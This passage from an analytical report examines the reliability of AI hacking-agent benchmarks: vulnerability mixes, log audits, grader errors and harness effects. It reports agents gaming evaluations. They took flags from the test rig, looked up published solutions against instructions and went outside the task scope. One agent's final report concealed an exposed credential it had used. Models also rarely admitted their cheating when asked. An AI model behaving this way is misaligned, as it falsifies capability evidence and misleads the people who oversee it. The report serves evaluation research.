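| One large AI rewrite (Xint) | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Injection flaws were rare in the small applications, but the two injection categories together account for 41 of the 238 findings in the rewrite. Access-control flaws were also much more numerous, with 66 in the rewrite and 22 across all 27 small applications. Xint suggests that a model can easily check whether a user owns a post, but in a large application it has to add the right check at hundreds of endpoints and misses a few. Xint rightly calls this a hypothesis, since the one rewritten system differs from the small applications in history and programming language as well as size.

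Separate evidence supports the finding about small applications, at least for database injection. Von Arx and colleagues found it in no more than 1% of the working BaxBench applications that models wrote, but found cross-site scripting in 12% to 14%.

Access control problems are also common in tests by human professionals. Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* reports that they are the second most common type of finding in the company's web application tests. It cites Cobalt's 2026 report, which covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026). Security Careers Help's *Beyond the Scan* ranks server misconfiguration first in Cobalt's web and API tests, at 28.4%, but that figure probably comes from an earlier edition of the report.

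BreachLock, another testing company, attributes most critical and high-severity findings in its 2026 web and internal network tests to broken access control and privilege escalation. DIO Times' *BreachLock's 2025 Pentesting Intelligence Report Analyzes 4,200+ Pentests* (2025) reports that broken access control made up 32% of high-severity findings the year before. Injection topped OWASP's list of the ten main web security risks for most of its history, but NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) notes that it has since fallen to third and then fifth, behind broken access control. NVISO also warns that the categories have become broad and that sorting flaws into them is subjective.

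These counts cover only organisations that pay for tests, and they leave out any flaws the testers missed or weren't allowed to look for. Few clients would let a tester overload a live server, so resource exhaustion probably turns up less often in such reports than in a scan of source code. Still, the sources agree that access control matters a great deal, so a benchmark dominated by injection is a doubtful sample of the flaws in real software.

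Nearly a quarter of VAST's flaws are in access control, so Cobalt's complaint that manufactured benchmarks never assess it is too strong. The more serious difference from real applications is in how an agent finds these flaws. VAST gives the agent a list of the relevant addresses, field names and object identifiers as soon as it logs in. In Xint's example from the field, a user who manages one message board can also edit another. To notice that, a tester has to find both boards and work out who should be allowed to edit each.

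Generated applications can be much smaller than real ones. The scenarios that von Arx and colleagues generated have 2.9 endpoints on average, and the hardest group has five. Cobalt says its agent typically finds over 100 endpoints in a standard test and maps more than 400 routes across several user roles. Cobalt sells automated and human testing, so it has a reason to stress how complicated real applications are, but even a much lower count would be far higher than in the generated scenarios.

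Generators also leave out flaws that are hard to verify. Von Arx and colleagues excluded resource exhaustion from their main results because both the generated attacks and the experts' attacks often gave wrong results for it. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that a reviewer must know how many requests the service should handle, and the code often doesn't record that number. A test builder who wants clear answers has good reason to leave resource exhaustion out, even though it was the largest category in Theori's small applications.

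An unrepresentative mix of weaknesses can change which agent comes first, as the earlier calculation with two hypothetical agents showed. Real agents also have uneven strengths. In *CWE-bench*, where agents repair flaws rather than exploit them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lead outright in three of ten weakness classes, Gemini 4 Argon leads in two and Muse Wonder in one. Their overall scores are within three points of each other, so a modest change in the mix could reorder them.

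### Whether generators and agents share blind spots

A language model that tends to overlook some kind of flaw will rarely put it in a test, so an agent running on a similar model will rarely lose points for missing it. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, call this risk circularity. They warn that generated tasks could drift towards the narrow set of flaws that particular training data favours. They suggest varying the models, training data, tools and sampling settings, which they think would limit the bias but not remove it. They argue these points without testing them experimentally.

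Von Arx and colleagues tested whether models score better on a benchmark they helped program. They generated 40 more scenarios using a different set of models, with Gemini 3 Pro in control, and compared the scores of 14 models on the two benchmarks. Four of the models had helped make the first benchmark, four had helped make the second, and six had made neither. The researchers used those six to adjust for differences in difficulty and found that models had no systematic advantage on the benchmark they had helped make. The two benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91 for secure code.

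This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that applications generated by GPT-5 favour GPT-5, but weaker evidence against blind spots that models have in common. All six outsiders came from companies whose other models had helped to make one of the benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet counted as an outsider, although Claude 4 Sonnet had written applications for the first benchmark. If a whole family of models shares an advantage, the outsiders may share it too, and the adjustment would hide part of it. If every current model overlooks the same flaw, both benchmarks will omit it and their results can still agree. The high correlation is also partly due to the wide range of models tested, from a small open model to the best commercial ones.

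A comparison with human experts can reveal flaws that two generators both miss. Among 2,227 working applications, the generated attacks missed 164 that the experts' attacks had flagged as insecure, mostly because they didn't check whether passwords were stored unprotected. Von Arx and colleagues found that the controlling model had usually considered the missing flaw, but the system dropped it while refining the attacks. So these gaps came mainly from the filter that removes unreliable tests. More varied models wouldn't necessarily close them, because each generator's attacks would still have to pass through a similar filter.

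An attacking agent might also find its way around an application more easily if a similar model chose the layout and the names, but this experiment couldn't have detected this. Testing for it would mean giving agents applications written by their own model, by other models and by people, with the same flaws in each.

Circularity also affects the count of flaws in AI-written code, because the scanner, Xint, is itself AI-powered. Xint scanned each application only once, and some of the flaws that seem rare in Theori's study may be ones that it rarely finds.

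### When language models also write the real software

Generated targets might become more realistic even if their builders change nothing, because companies also use language models to write the software they run. Jaswal and Baghel (2026) write in *AWE* that modern web applications are increasingly built with AI assistance. If the same models write both the test applications and the real ones, both should reflect the models' coding habits and contain some of the same mistakes. *CWE-bench* takes the opposite position, that generated code bases fall outside the distribution of real software. It gives this as a reason for building on real repositories but does not measure how much the two differ.

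Theori's study suggests that applications can have different mixes of vulnerabilities even when AI wrote all of them. AI wrote the small applications and carried out the large rewrite, yet resource exhaustion was 36% of the findings in one group and 9% in the other. A company's main product is usually closer to the rewrite, with years of features, many user roles and code left over from earlier versions, all of which are missing from a benchmark application like a generated three-endpoint budget ledger.

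The argument works better for small applications that people without security training put online. Xint's message boards came from a request much like what such a person might type, with no security advice. A test application made that way could be nearly identical to a real one, provided the builder leaves the model's own mistakes in place.

The spread of AI-written software may even widen the gap between benchmarks with planted flaws and real applications. If new applications contain fewer textbook injection flaws because models avoid them, a test set with a large share of those flaws will resemble older software more than new. Such a test remains useful because plenty of older software is still running, but its results would be less relevant to a company that had recently rebuilt its systems.

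## What audits of individual runs show about a solved target

A solve proves only that the agent submitted the right flag. Finding out how it got the flag requires reading the run's log, which records each command the agent gave and each reply it received. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect cases from many kinds of test in which reading the logs changed what a score meant. Some scores were too high because agents had found shortcuts, and others were too low because of a missing tool or a faulty grader. Audits of hacking agents have found many examples of both problems.

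### An audit of runs on Argus

*Watching Agents Work*, which Koyalwar presented at a security conference in August 2026, describes how agents behaved on Argus, Pensar's set of 60 web applications. Koyalwar is a researcher at ProjectDiscovery, which sells the hacking agent Neo, but his findings cast doubt on high scores in general, including Neo's.

Koyalwar discarded six of the applications as broken. He used the other 54 for black-box tests of several Anthropic models and four open-weight models, which anyone can download.

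Half of all solves left the path that the challenge's author had planned. Koyalwar adds that "27% of them" found a genuinely different exploit, which could mean 27% of all solves or 27% of the half that left the path, about 14% of all solves. The first reading fits better with his finding that, in a subset of runs he checked for side channels, roughly a quarter got the flag through one, such as an exposed credential. Subtracting 27% from the 50% that left the path gives 23%, which is close to a quarter, while subtracting 14% gives 36%. The match could be a coincidence, because the subset may not be typical. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026), a trade-press report on the talk, omits the 27% figure.

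The agent got flags from six applications without attacking them, in one case by making an ordinary purchase. In several other runs, it took the flag from the test rig, the software that hosts and scores the test. Koyalwar doesn't say whether these six applications are the six he discarded. If they are, they may also have affected ProjectDiscovery's earlier test, in which Neo solved 51 of all 60. Excluding the six would change Neo's score to 45 of 54 (83%) if it had solved them all without an attack, or 51 of 54 (94%) if they had been impossible to solve.

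In one run, the agent's attack on the planned flaw was working by the sixth turn. On the eleventh, the agent came across an exposed credential and used it to take the flag. Its final report described a clean solve and didn't mention the credential, which a real client would have wanted to know about and change.

Koyalwar also read 54 failed runs by hand, a number that matches the count of usable applications only by coincidence. In 46 of these runs, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. In one, it never found the flaw. He doesn't classify the other seven. The 54 runs can't be all the failures. The best model, Kimi K3, failed on nine applications, and two models from another family solved 32 and 26. If those two also faced all 54 applications, the three models failed 59 times in total. Koyalwar describes the failures he read as those in the "admissible set" but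 doesn't explain what made a run admissible.

One discovery failure in 54 is a very low rate, and it probably wouldn't hold on a large live system. The agents seldom explored methodically. They usually guessed the type of flaw from the look of a feature, and the guess was usually right. Guessing correctly is easier in a small application built around one planted flaw, because it has few features and one of them exists to hold the flaw. A real application can have far more endpoints, and most of them presumably have no flaw. Koyalwar claims only that guessing beat method "on these targets".

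He also argues that the models solved the applications rather than recalling solutions, because each deployment had a new flag. The models couldn't have memorised a new flag, but they could still have memorised how to get it, since Argus comes with a working exploit script for every application, as ProjectDiscovery noted when it prepared the benchmark.

Kimi K3 solved 45 of the 54 applications, or 83%. With so few targets, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 91%. The open models solved 52 applications between them and Anthropic's solved 48, and Koyalwar rightly declines to rank the two groups on a difference of four. But the interval covers only chance, and whether the solves are real is a bigger uncertainty. If a quarter of Kimi K3's solves came through side channels, about 34 real ones remain, or 63%, which is below the bottom of the interval.

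### Where recovered flags come from

Koyalwar read his logs by hand, which limited how many runs he could judge. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work. They ran six leading models on 240 challenges from four older sets of flag exercises, for a total of 1,435 attempts. The exercises include code-breaking and reverse engineering as well as web hacking.

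The audit program first puts everything the agent did into a single sequence of actions and replies. A language model labels each action with a stage of penetration testing, from gathering information to exploitation. The program then finds where the flag first appeared and where the agent first genuinely exploited the target. A solve counts as genuine if the exploit came before the flag and the flag came from the target.

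Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the runs separately, to limit any bias towards models from a judge's own family. Security researchers then re-judged 92 runs without seeing the automated verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7% of the verdicts of no demonstrated exploit. People also made the final decision in all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

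The agents recovered 1,056 flags, and Milner and colleagues traced 72.9% of them to an attack the agent had carried out. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the answer in its reasoning without running anything, and human reviewers verified the derivation. These probably deserve credit as skill, as breaking a cipher on paper would, but not as evidence that the agent can attack a running system. The remaining 16.2% had neither an executed attack nor a verified derivation to support them.

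The shares differ a good deal between benchmarks. The table gives the median of the six models.

| Benchmark | Runs that recovered a flag | Share of those flags won by an executed attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Cybench was the hardest set and had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31% of captured flags against 8.6% on CTFTiny. Much of that difference arises because agents honestly solved fewer tasks on Cybench. As a share of all runs, unsupported flags were roughly 11% on Cybench and 7% on CTFTiny. If agents stumble on exposed flags at a similar rate on every benchmark, those flags will make up more of the score when honest solves are rare. A hard benchmark with a low solve rate is therefore no safer from this error than an easy one.

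In 151 of the unsupported cases, the challenge itself had exposed the flag. Only 17 involved a memorised solution or an outside source, so a builder who addressed only training data would miss most of these cases.

When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%, so the original scores overstated the agents' level by similar proportions. The effect on the ranking is less clear. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60, which the researchers treat as a sign of instability, but with six models that figure is compatible with anything from no relation to near agreement. The drops are also so similar that a model could overtake the leader only if it was already close. For example, it would need to start above about 65.6% to overtake a leader that started at 70%.

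A genuine solve also means something different here than on Argus. Milner and colleagues had no reference solutions, so they counted a real attack on an unplanned flaw as genuine, whereas Koyalwar counts the same attack as a departure from the intended path. If 27% of all Koyalwar's solves were real alternative attacks and the other divergent solves were shortcuts, about 77% of his flags came from real attacks, close to the 72.9% in the larger study.

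### Looking up the answer

Agents took far more shortcuts in a test that gave them web search. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges, many of which have published walkthroughs. All four researchers work at Dreadnode, a security company whose software ran the tests. They ran each model once with no rule about shortcuts, once with an instruction not to look up the solution or read the flag from the test's files, and once with a warning that doing either meant automatic failure. A language model judged every log, a pattern-matching program searched for shortcuts it had missed, and people settled the disputed cases.

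With no rule in force, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved what the researchers call cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it in about 0.3% of its logs, and another group found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues mark a pass as cheated if the agent searched for the challenge by name, whether or not the search supplied the answer. CAISI counted a run only if the agent solved the challenge with an answer it found online, and found four such runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Dreadnode's agents also had search tools and no instruction against searching for the challenges. The 37% is therefore a poor estimate of how many flags agents copy in general,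 though it shows how high a score can go when a test lets agents look up answers.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked sometimes went outside the scope of a hacking task or broke its rules. The rates ran from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI says these are lower bounds on attempts, because its automated monitor can miss some. It reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. It can't rely on the models' own accounts, because when it asked, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

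Correcting a score by discarding the cheated passes can badly understate a model's ability. With no rule against shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but only 8 of Opus 4.8's passes were clean, compared with 15 of GPT-5.5's. Counting only clean passes would put GPT-5.5 far ahead. When the instructions forbade shortcuts, however, Opus 4.8 solved 20 challenges cleanly and GPT-5.5 solved 17. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of one model can differ by about four challenges through chance, so the difference between 20 and 17 is not a meaningful lead. Opus 4.8's rise from 8 to 20 is much too large to be chance, which shows that it had looked up answers to challenges it could solve.

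Among the 21 models with valid results both without a rule and with the milder instruction, the average total pass rate stayed at about 42%, while clean solves rose from 27% to 36%. The gap between total passes and clean solves therefore shrank by more than half when the agents had to do the work themselves. A cheated pass doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the target itself, so counting it as a failure can distort a ranking as much as counting it as a success.

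### Errors in the grader

Sometimes the agent breaks no rule and the grading is wrong. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe several such errors in their own benchmark of known vulnerabilities. In one kind of task, the agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only that something had contacted the server, so agents running on GPT-4o got credit for contacting it themselves. For one type of database attack, the grader looked for a particular command in the database's records, so an agent could pass by placing the command where the database would never run it. Two other tasks counted a failed login as a success.

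Repairing the server check affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%. Repairing the database check affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. The 32.5% is probably a relative fall, which would take a score of 20% down to 13.5%. It can't be in percentage points on the full benchmark, because nine of the 40 tasks make up only 22.5% of it. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a conference paper on the checklist that guided these repairs, reports a 33% reduction in overestimation.

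Version 2.0 corrects these errors, but scores from earlier versions are still in circulation. The researchers caught the server error because a fairly weak model kept solving a complicated task. An equally faulty grade for a strong model on an easy task might have gone unnoticed.

CAISI found similar loopholes in its private version of CVE-Bench. Across 15 tasks, models including Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o caused the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. This kind of error can raise every agent's score together, so agreement between agents doesn't rule it out.

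### When a score is too low

In most of Koyalwar's failed runs, the agent had found the right flaw. In one, it named the vulnerability and the technique three times over forty turns but did something else each time. In another, it worked out the whole attack but failed because of a formatting mistake in a single request. In a third, it read the correct server name from a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server.

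Failures like these may come from an elicitation gap rather than a lack of ability, but they don't prove there is one. A model that can describe an attack but always gets the request wrong can't carry out the attack in any useful sense. Koyalwar tried two ways of separating inability from poor elicitation, but the results differed by a factor of about five, and he says he can't yet distinguish the two causes.

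ProjectDiscovery reports that almost all of Neo's nine failures on Argus ended when the agent reached its $20 budget limit, usually while it was on the right track. ProjectDiscovery itself judged which runs were on the right track, and it concedes that a larger budget might not have been enough to solve them.

A better test of the gap keeps the model fixed and changes how it uses its attempts. *CyberEvolver* did this with four open models on three hacking benchmarks. In the ordinary condition, an unchanged agent tried each target up to 16 times. Raising the number of tries from 4 to 16 added only 1.4 percentage points, but the models could still solve more targets. In the other condition, the system studied each failed attempt and rewrote the agent's prompts, skills and handling of output before the next one. With the same limit of 16 attempts per target, it solved 13.6 percentage points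 more on average than the unchanged agent. The largest gain was for Qwen3-235B on AutoPenBench, from 24.3% to 63.6%.

The later agents benefited from what earlier ones had learned about the same target, so only part of that gain is hidden ability. Still, the model could clearly do more than the unchanged agent's score after 16 tries suggested. The result also matters for the field because an attacker there can study a failed attempt and try again.

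Broken targets can lower scores as well as raise them. When ProjectDiscovery prepared Argus, it found applications that downloaded the latest version of a component, which no longer contained the planted flaw. Any agent would fail on these applications, however good it was. Kirgis and colleagues list comparable errors outside hacking, including a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on a set of software tasks by 16%. They also point out that graders usually count a refusal as a failure, although it may reflect the developer's safety rules rather than a lack of skill.

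Koyalwar's solve rates could overstate or understate how well agents exploit web applications. He concludes from the elicitation gap that every solve rate he reports "is a floor rather than a ceiling", but his own audit found flags that agents took from the test rig or received without exploiting anything, and those raise the score. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel, because they have different causes. One agent's score may be raised mostly by exposed flags while another's is lowered mostly by its limited budget.

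The elicitation gap matters more to a regulator than to a client. A client buys the whole agent, so any ability the agent doesn't draw out of its model doesn't help on that engagement. A regulator has to worry that someone else will build a better harness around the same model.

### Whether an unintended solve should count

The argument against counting a solve that used a loophole is that it no longer measures what the test was built to measure. CAISI argues in the *Background* to its audit that the evaluator's intent is what matters, whether or not the agent broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing wrong. If a loophole exists only in the test, success through it won't carry over outside the test. CAISI adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

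Unintended solves also make the breakdown by type of flaw less reliable. A buyer who reweights a benchmark to match the flaws in a real company needs to know that a solve counted under access control came from exploiting an access control flaw. If agents left the planned path in half of all solves, as on Argus, many solves may be counted under the wrong type.

The case for counting an unintended solution is that attackers don't care what a system's builder intended. CVE-Bench's original rules accepted any route to the required outcome. In one run that CAISI classes as cheating, GPT-4o was supposed to take a server offline through a particular flaw but flooded it with data instead, which would have served a criminal just as well. Koyalwar lists credential harvesting among the parts of a tester's job that benchmarks neglect, and some of his side-channel solves used it. He also notes that agents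 found ways out of the test in the places a human tester checks first after getting into a machine.

Both arguments are right about different runs, depending on whether the same opening could exist at a real company. An unplanned flaw in the application meets this test, and may be better evidence than the planned one because nobody arranged for it to be there. A published walkthrough does not, since nobody has written one for a company's private systems. Exposed credentials are harder to judge. Real companies do leave them exposed, but a benchmark builder's carelessness doesn't show how often that happens.

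Attacks on the test rig should be judged differently, because they may show real skill and still count against the agent. Koyalwar saw agents treat the rig as part of the challenge, most often when they couldn't find the intended way in. Nobody had told them it was out of bounds. In an engagement, an agent that moves onto a neighbouring system has gone outside the agreed scope, even if it finds something there. But somebody assessing what a criminal could do with the same model would count that run as a success.

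A single solve rate can't serve both a buyer and a regulator, but a log audit can record how an agent solved a target separately from whether it did. CAISI's automated reviewers can already attach an "unintended solution" label to a score, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. With such labels, a buyer could exclude the runs that left the agreed scope, while a regulator could keep them.

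## Experiments that change the harness, and whether models change places

Logs can suggest that a harness limited a model's performance, but measuring the effect requires changing the harness while keeping the model and targets fixed. Several groups have done this, a few with hacking agents and more with coding agents, and the scores often changed a lot.

Changing the harness can shift scores a lot without changing the ranking, because a gain that every model shares leaves the gaps between them the same. Two models change places only if the new harness helps the lower-scoring one more, by a margin larger than the original lead. Many published comparisons report only the total change in score, which doesn't separate the shared gain from the gains that differ between models.

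### One model in fifteen harnesses

In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems on one model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. Thirteen were open-source hacking harnesses, which the paper calls frameworks. The other two were general coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, given little more than a short prompt and a terminal. Each system attempted 22 of XBOW's challenges twice, earning 2, 3 or 5 points per solve depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130. Scores ranged from 18 (14% of the maximum) for an adapted version of PentestGPT to 88 (68%) for CTFSOLVER.

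More than 15 researchers spent four months reading the logs, and many of the failures they describe are engineering faults. When the CHYing framework shortened its history, it kept only the ten latest messages, so the agent forgot its early findings and repeated itself. H-Pentest began summarising after 6,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), which erased clues the agent hadn't yet followed up. Tinyctfer made the model write a Python script for each attempt, and when the application rejected an attempt, the framework recorded the rejection but not the application's explanation. Cruiser's background knowledge store included example passwords that misled the agent at the login page. When Peng and colleagues removed the store, Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57.

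The two coding agents scored 72 and 69, better than nine of the 13 purpose-built frameworks. Two of the frameworks run on top of those agents and scored 77 and 68. The four harnesses based on mature products were therefore within 9 points of one another, while the other 11 spread over 70 points. Much of the range seems to come from faults in research prototypes, which few buyers would be choosing between. Small gaps mean little, because solving a hard challenge once is worth 5 points and each framework had only two tries.

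This comparison used one model, so it can't show whether another model would have gained or lost as much from each framework. Peng and colleagues also varied the model. In XBow-Competition, the framework that runs on Kimi CLI, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94, the original DeepSeek model 77, DeepSeek's reasoning model 68 and GPT-5.2 55. They conclude that developers need to adapt frameworks to particular models. That is plausible, since models differ in how they use the same tools, but a low score in one framework could also mean the model is worse at these challenges.

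### Hacking tests that vary both model and harness

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, tested three models in each of five agent designs, ranging from a single agent to several agents under a coordinator. Each of the 20 targets had 15 to 44 lines of code and one flaw. The agents attacked every target both with and without its source code, for 600 runs. A run succeeded if the agent named the right type of flaw and confirmed it with a working exploit. Average success ranged from 36.7% to 64.2% across the five designs, but only from 47.5% to 52.0% across the three models.

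Much of the difference between designs probably comes from the number of tries. The best design runs three copies of the single agent and keeps the strongest result, which cost about three times as much per run. In the worst design, a planner lists suspected flaws but the agent tests only the first. The plain single agent works down its whole list and succeeded in 50.8% of runs. The three-copy design beat it by 20 points when the agents had no source code and by about 7 when they did. This is good evidence that extra tries help, especially on harder targets, but weaker evidence that one style of coordination beats another.

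The experiment was too small to show whether models changed places. Each pairing of a model with a design had 40 runs, so the 4.5-point gap between the best and worst models amounts to about two runs per design, which is too few to distinguish a real swap from luck.

The best evidence from hacking that harnesses help models unevenly is Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*. Wiz, which sells cloud security software, tested 25 pairings of four coding agents with eight models on 257 challenges. It allowed up to three tries at each and scored the answers with fixed rules rather than a language model. The same model's score could change by more than 40 points depending on which agent ran it.

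Agents also did better with models from their own company. Google's Gemini CLI averaged 39.9% with Gemini models and 18.8% with others. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 37.5% with Claude models and 28.5% with others.

These gaps are unlikely without some special fit between model and agent, even if the Gemini and Claude models are much better than the other two, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. If all eight models ran in both agents, and switching agents changed every model's score by the same amount, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 would have to average slightly below zero in Gemini CLI to produce the four averages, which is impossible. This is only a rough check, because Wiz ran 25 of the 32 possible pairings and the averages may cover different sets of models.

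Developers train models with particular harnesses, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out, and this may explain the advantage. The advantage may also arise because one company's agent connects badly to another company's model. Either way, uneven effects of this size could easily reorder models, although group averages don't show which models changed places. Most of the challenges also differ from attacking a live application, since 176 of the 257 involve detecting known flaws in Python, Go or Java code.

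Researchers can keep some of these effects out of a model comparison by running every model in the same simple harness. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) provides one in 630 lines of Python, while the core code of three other hacking agents runs from 1,822 to 9,100 lines. Happe and Cito used it to run two models five times each against a practice network of Windows servers. Claude Opus 4.7 took over an average of 38 accounts an hour and Gemini 3 Flash took over 16. The rates varied widely between runs, with deviations of about 20 for Opus and 8 for Gemini. Each model captured all three parts of the network in three of its five runs. Each account cost $0.74 with Opus and $0.11 with Gemini.

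Even in a fixed harness, then, the better model depends on whether the tester cares most about speed, coverage or cost. Testing models in a shared harness also ranks them only in that harness. If the harness suits one model, every comparison made with it will favour that model.

### A pair of models that changed places

The clearest published reversals in model rankings come from coding tests, where agents repair bugs in real software. Like hacking, this work requires agents to run many commands in sequence and recover from mistakes, but there is no defender and the agent can read all the code. So the results are evidence about harnesses in general and only indirect evidence about hacking agents.

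In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such repairs. Their minimal harness gave the model its tools and a growing record of the run. The improved harness shortened that record and retried tools that failed. The full harness also checked each step and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Each score below is the average of two runs.

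| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In the minimal harness, GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by *D* = 2.5 points. Moving to the full harness adds 8.5 points to GPT-5.4's score and 13.0 to GLM-5.1's, so GPT-5.4's lead changes by Δ = −4.5. The order reverses because Δ has the opposite sign to *D* and is larger in absolute value, and GLM-5.1 leads by 2.0 points in the full harness. Moving only to the improved harness adds 3.5 points to GPT-5.4's score and 4.0 to GLM-5.1's, so Δ is −0.5 and GPT-5.4 stays ahead.

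Zhang and colleagues make nine comparisons, each of two models on two harnesses, and count six in which changing the harness reverses the models' order. Three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one task in 200 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. In their grid, the variance between harnesses is 7.8 times the variance between models. About 90% of the harness variance comes from the rise in the three models' average score, from 53.2% in the minimal harness to 58.0% and 63.2% in the other two. The other 10% or so comes from chance and from harnesses helping some models more than others. That was enough to change the models' order because their averages over the three harnesses are within 2 points of one another. Zhang and colleagues chose these models for their nearly equal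 scores on a public leaderboard, and they don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 applies elsewhere.

In an older comparison they cite, the models' scores were further apart, and the models kept their order when the harness changed. On another set of repairs, switching harness cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Each model lost 34 points, so Claude stayed 22 points ahead.

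### Separating the harness from luck

A 2-point lead on 100 tasks might disappear in a rerun, where each model attempts the same tasks again in the same harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared each change of harness with a rerun. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source harness. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

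When Liu and Han averaged over the seven models, no harness was reliably better than another. They also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 mostly easier tasks, where they could show that eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. They also give an example of how a single run can mislead. With one model, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second, two of them were 3.4 points apart, a statistically significant gap.

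These findings seem to conflict with the large effects that Zhang and colleagues report, but that group built its harnesses to range from bare to elaborate, while Liu and Han used three finished products as shipped. The hacking results from Peng and colleagues fit the same pattern, since the two mature coding agents scored about the same and the prototypes didn't.

Liu and Han's reruns also give a rough idea of how much luck could have contributed to GLM-5.1 overtaking GPT-5.4. If a rerun changes the outcome of 10% of the tasks, a rate between those they found on the larger set and on the hard tasks, luck alone would typically move Δ by about 3 points, even after averaging two runs. The observed 4.5 points would then be suggestive but not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs never differed by more than one task, which would make luck a much less likely explanation for the reversal.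 But such consistency is surprising, given that Liu and Han cite a study in which repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

Liu and Han's own data contain a stronger reversal. Two of their models, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each made 90 attempts at the hard tasks in each harness:

| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY4-Preview | 50 solved | 47 solved | 45 solved |
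| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41 solved | 47 solved | 54 solved |

HY4-Preview leads by 10 points in mini-SWE-agent but trails by 10 in OpenCode, so Δ is −20 points. Given how much results usually change between reruns, chance alone would typically produce a swing of 5 or 6 points. This is the clearest case among 21 possible pairs of models, so the true swing is probably smaller. It may also be specific to those 45 tasks. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were within 2 points of each other, but HY4-Preview wasn't tested.

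The four models on the larger set finished in the same order in all three harnesses, even though Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that hits the length limit, and 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts ended this way. In OpenCode, its lead over Qwen3.6-35B-A3B shrank from about 8 points to 3.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored at least 93% in every harness, and no other model reached 85%.

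Liu and Han found a much smaller advantage than Wiz did for models running in their own company's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved no more of the hard tasks in Claude Code than in other harnesses. On the larger set it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, they cite another study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in a different one. The size of the advantage may therefore depend on how closely a company has trained its model around its own harness.

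Hacking benchmarks are usually too small for such comparisons. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between harnesses only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. Argus has 60 applications, and Peng and colleagues used 22 challenges. Reversals are even harder to detect because Δ is a difference between two differences, each of which adds noise.

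A ratio can make a result from a small sample look more impressive than it is. Gertler and colleagues cite a sixfold difference between two coding harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 2% in one and 12% in the other. The test had 50 tasks, so the model solved one in the first harness and six in the second.

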